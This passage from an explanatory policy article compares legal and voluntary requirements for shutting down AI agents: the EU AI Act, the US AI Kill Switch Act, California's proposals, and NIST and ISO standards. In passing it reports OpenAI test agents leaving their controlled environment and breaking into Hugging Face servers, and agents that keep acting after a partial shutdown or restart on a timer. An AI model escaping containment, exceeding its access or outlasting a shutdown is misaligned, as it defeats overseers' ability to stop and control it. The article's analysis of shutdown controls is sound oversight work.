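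Article 14 defines neither "halt" nor "safe state". For the office robot, a safe state would plausibly include having its motors off and no payment half-finished. But the paragraph doesn't mention credentials, sub-agents or restarts. An agent that halts tonight and restarts on a timer tomorrow might satisfy the wording without being fully shut down in the sense used here.

The requirement doesn't apply yet. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the amendments moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

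Spain's AI supervisory agency gives a more specific reading in its non-binding guide to human oversight (AESIA, 2025). The guide recommends that every high-risk system, whatever its level of autonomy, have a mechanism for its "immediate deactivation" and a business continuity plan for restoring the work it supported. In one of the guide's invented examples, an AI system proposes insulin doses for a doctor to approve. Switching that system off at once could leave a patient without a dose, so the halt is safe only if someone has planned another way to provide it.

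AESIA also generally recommends that a person approve each action of a high-risk system beforehand. If an agent asks for this approval through a speaker, cutting the speaker removes the approval step and leaves the agent running.

A draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, may eventually make the stop requirement more precise. It covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and was still under development when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025. Once the EU has formally adopted such a standard, suppliers that follow it can presume they meet the legal requirements it covers.

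### The US AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the most detailed American proposal on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference
- end users' access to the technology
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
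- shut the technology down

A partial shutdown doesn't stop inference, because the office agent's model keeps producing outputs from emails and files. Stopping inference would end those outputs, but it wouldn't stop running scripts or revoke the agent's access rights. The bill lists "shut down" separately from stopping inference, which suggests that it means something more, but the term isn't among the nine that the bill defines. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write the mandatory rules and 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down, so companies might have to build the control before they receive the detailed guidance.

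A partial shutdown is more likely to count as one of the bill's graduated measures. The department would have to consider requiring responses that match the severity and urgency of the risk, including slowing inference, reducing computing power, disabling or restricting a capability, suspending the system, and moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. A developer that turned off a model's ability to process images and produce speech would be disabling two capabilities. A technician who unplugs the camera on a customer's robot has a similar effect on that one robot, but the bill's duties fall on the developer.

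These smaller measures can still leave an agent many chances to do harm. The agent in an earlier example had 240 turns before it was suspended. If it were slowed to a tenth of its speed, it would still have 24, and it may need only one to make a payment.

In an emergency, the department could order a company to take any of the four actions. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order itself, and officials would not get direct access to its servers. The company would have to act "as soon as practicable", preserve the model and its operating records, and confirm that it had complied. The department would have to verify compliance through an audit, operating data, an inspection or another forensic review, which could draw on the traffic and credential checks described earlier. The bill sets no maximum time for the stop itself.

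The bill applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at market prices for cloud computing, if the company offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. Violations could cost up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions. A minor violation or technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it.

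It is doubtful that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it. The bill covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The government could argue that this exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill describes red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The models were also experimental, so they may not have met the bill's conditions about outside users and revenue. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, still presents the bill as a response to the break-in.

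In mid-September, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed the bill as under consideration. Like any bill in the current Congress, it lapses if it hasn't become law by 3 January 2027.

### California from SB 1047 to the November proposals

California came close to requiring a shutdown control two years earlier. Senate Bill 1047 would have required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a covered model, according to the legislature's summary in LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. The final version of the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training and the operation of the model and its derivatives, to the extent that the developer controlled them.

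A partial shutdown clearly doesn't meet this definition. The definition is also unusual in mentioning training, which matters because several of OpenAI's incidents in 2026 began before the models reached customers. But the definition covers models and doesn't mention the accounts or unfinished work of an agent built on one.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The following year he signed SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as a compromise that requires transparency from developers.

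Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026, when he asked state agencies in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) whether the law should require a "kill switch" for the most capable ("frontier") models, with regular checks by an independent organisation that it works. The order doesn't define "kill switch" or require anyone to build one, so it gives no basis for deciding whether a partial shutdown would count.

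The agencies' recommendations, published in November, go further. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which summarises an Anadolu report, describes a proposal that would let California officials order a halt if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the danger has passed.

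In principle, this could make a partial shutdown sufficient, because silencing an agent would be the least restrictive remedy if its voice were the only danger. But it is hard to think of a catastrophic threat that comes only from an agent's voice, and the threat from an agent breaking into other companies' servers certainly doesn't.

The proposals are not yet law. Saxena reported on 26 November, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it before he left office. Legislators return on 7 December and can then propose new bills, according to CalMatters.

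### Other proposals in Congress

The Stop Rogue AI Act is the federal proposal most relevant to the problems of an ordinary office. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced it on 9 September, but had not formally introduced it when WLRN described it a week later. The act would ask NIST to develop ways for organisations to discover and control AI agents. The guidance would cover tracking agents, verifying who built them, monitoring what they do and deciding whether a use is acceptable.

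That would help when a robot has gone silent and nobody remembers its agent, because the agent and its sub-agents should be on a list. But the proposal, as announced, covers finding and supervising agents and doesn't set a test for whether one has stopped.

Two other proposals would create emergency powers. The Frontier Act, introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The SAFE AI Act, which three representatives released in outline on 19 November, would let the government stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Neither was law on 23 November, according to *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an unsigned Bureau of AI blog post.

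### Voluntary standards

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is broader than any of the bills. Under the framework, organisations should have mechanisms, and people responsible for them, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. A separate provision covers decommissioning a system safely.

The three verbs could cover a partial shutdown. If the office robot were failing only as a receptionist, cutting its microphone and speaker could count as disengaging it from that role. If the problem were its supply orders, the same cut would not disengage it from ordering. The framework is voluntary and covers everything from spam filters to medical software, so it might not have been practical to define stopping precisely.

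ISO/IEC TS 8200, an international technical specification from 2024, covers the controllability of automated AI systems. It describes control largely as people's ability to observe a system's state, move it to another state, and take over from it when necessary. A partial shutdown gives people poor control in this sense because it changes the state of the robot's body but leaves the agent working, and it makes the agent's actual state harder to observe.

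The table compares the main texts.

| Text | Would cutting sensors and voice be enough? | Latest status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | No, the system has to come to a halt | Law, but the duty first applies in December 2027 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not as a stop, but possibly as a graduated measure | Introduced in July 2026; under consideration in mid-September |
| California SB 1047 | No, the model has to stop operating | Vetoed in 2024 |
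| California executive order | It leaves "kill switch" undefined | Issued in September 2026; led to the November proposals |
| California's November proposals | Only if the cut removed the threat | Draft legislation in late November 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | It sets no test for stopping | Announced in September 2026 |
| NIST framework | Possibly, if the fault lay in the sensors or voice | Voluntary |
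| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Probably not, because the agent's state is harder to observe | Voluntary |

### Objections to mandatory kill switches

Stopping a widely used model would also stop the services that depend on it. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this concern for businesses. If a developer stopped inference for everyone, the sub-agent that answers the office's mail would fail along with thousands of others, some of them halfway through a task. The developer usually can't see what a customer's agent was operating, so it can't bring that work to a safe state.

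The sponsors' answer is the graduated framework. The bill would also require officials to consider disruption to critical infrastructure, and the company to warn users where practicable. These measures help if the problem affects one account or one capability. If the whole model has to stop, a backup is useful only if it can do the same work, and an earlier version of the model may have the same fault. So customers still need their own continuity plans, as AESIA recommends.

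People also disagree about who should be able to order a shutdown. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who considers it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law to deal immediately with cyber intrusions. He thinks officials are far more likely to misuse it or create unforeseen problems. OpenAI's incidents partly support his doubt about speed, because the agents did much of their damage within hours and a government department would normally learn of an incident after the company did.

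Lieu's office replies that officials already intervene, but with unsuitable laws. It says the Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A specific law would at least set out who decides and how a company can object. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court, but the request would not suspend the order. Under California's proposal, an order would also take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to block it temporarily. Delaying every order until a court had ruled would protect companies better, but would make the power nearly useless in an emergency.

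The conditions for using the power matter as much as the appeal. Bureau of AI objects that California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" are judgements rather than measurements. The Kill Switch Act has some measurable triggers, such as ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage from unintended conduct. But it also counts any case in which a covered system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, that could include an agent that misunderstands an instruction and tidies the wrong folder. Orders must be proportionate, which should prevent a shutdown in that case, but the company might still have to report the incident.

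Thierer also worries that a mandate would create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the legal minimum and no longer competing to do better. But Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compares kill switches to car brakes in the sponsors' announcement and predicts that developers who can stop their agents will release products faster and win customers. Neither offers evidence from AI companies.

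Thierer's concern seems justified if nobody tests the switch. The Kill Switch Act specifically requires an audit only after an emergency order, so a company could go years without testing its shutdown control, although officials could demand more in the rules. California's proposal to make developers demonstrate a shutdown addresses this more directly, if the demonstration includes sub-agents and copies. Reason also presents the federal bill as a hasty reaction to a single incident. That criticism was fairer in July than it is now, after the Medicare breach and the UK tests.

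The most difficult objection is that developers can't stop models on hardware they don't control. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with a powerful enough computer can run a copy that has no connection to the developer. SB 1047 dealt with this by limiting the duty to models under the developer's control. The Kill Switch Act covers companies that provide their technology through a hosted service or similar mechanism. How they release weights is only a factor for officials to consider when they update the definitions.

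It is reasonable not to require developers to do what they can't. But this means an order to the developer would not stop an agent running on a downloaded model, and the law would depend on whoever operates the computer to shut it down. If the office robot used such a model on its rented server, only the company or its hosting provider could stop it.
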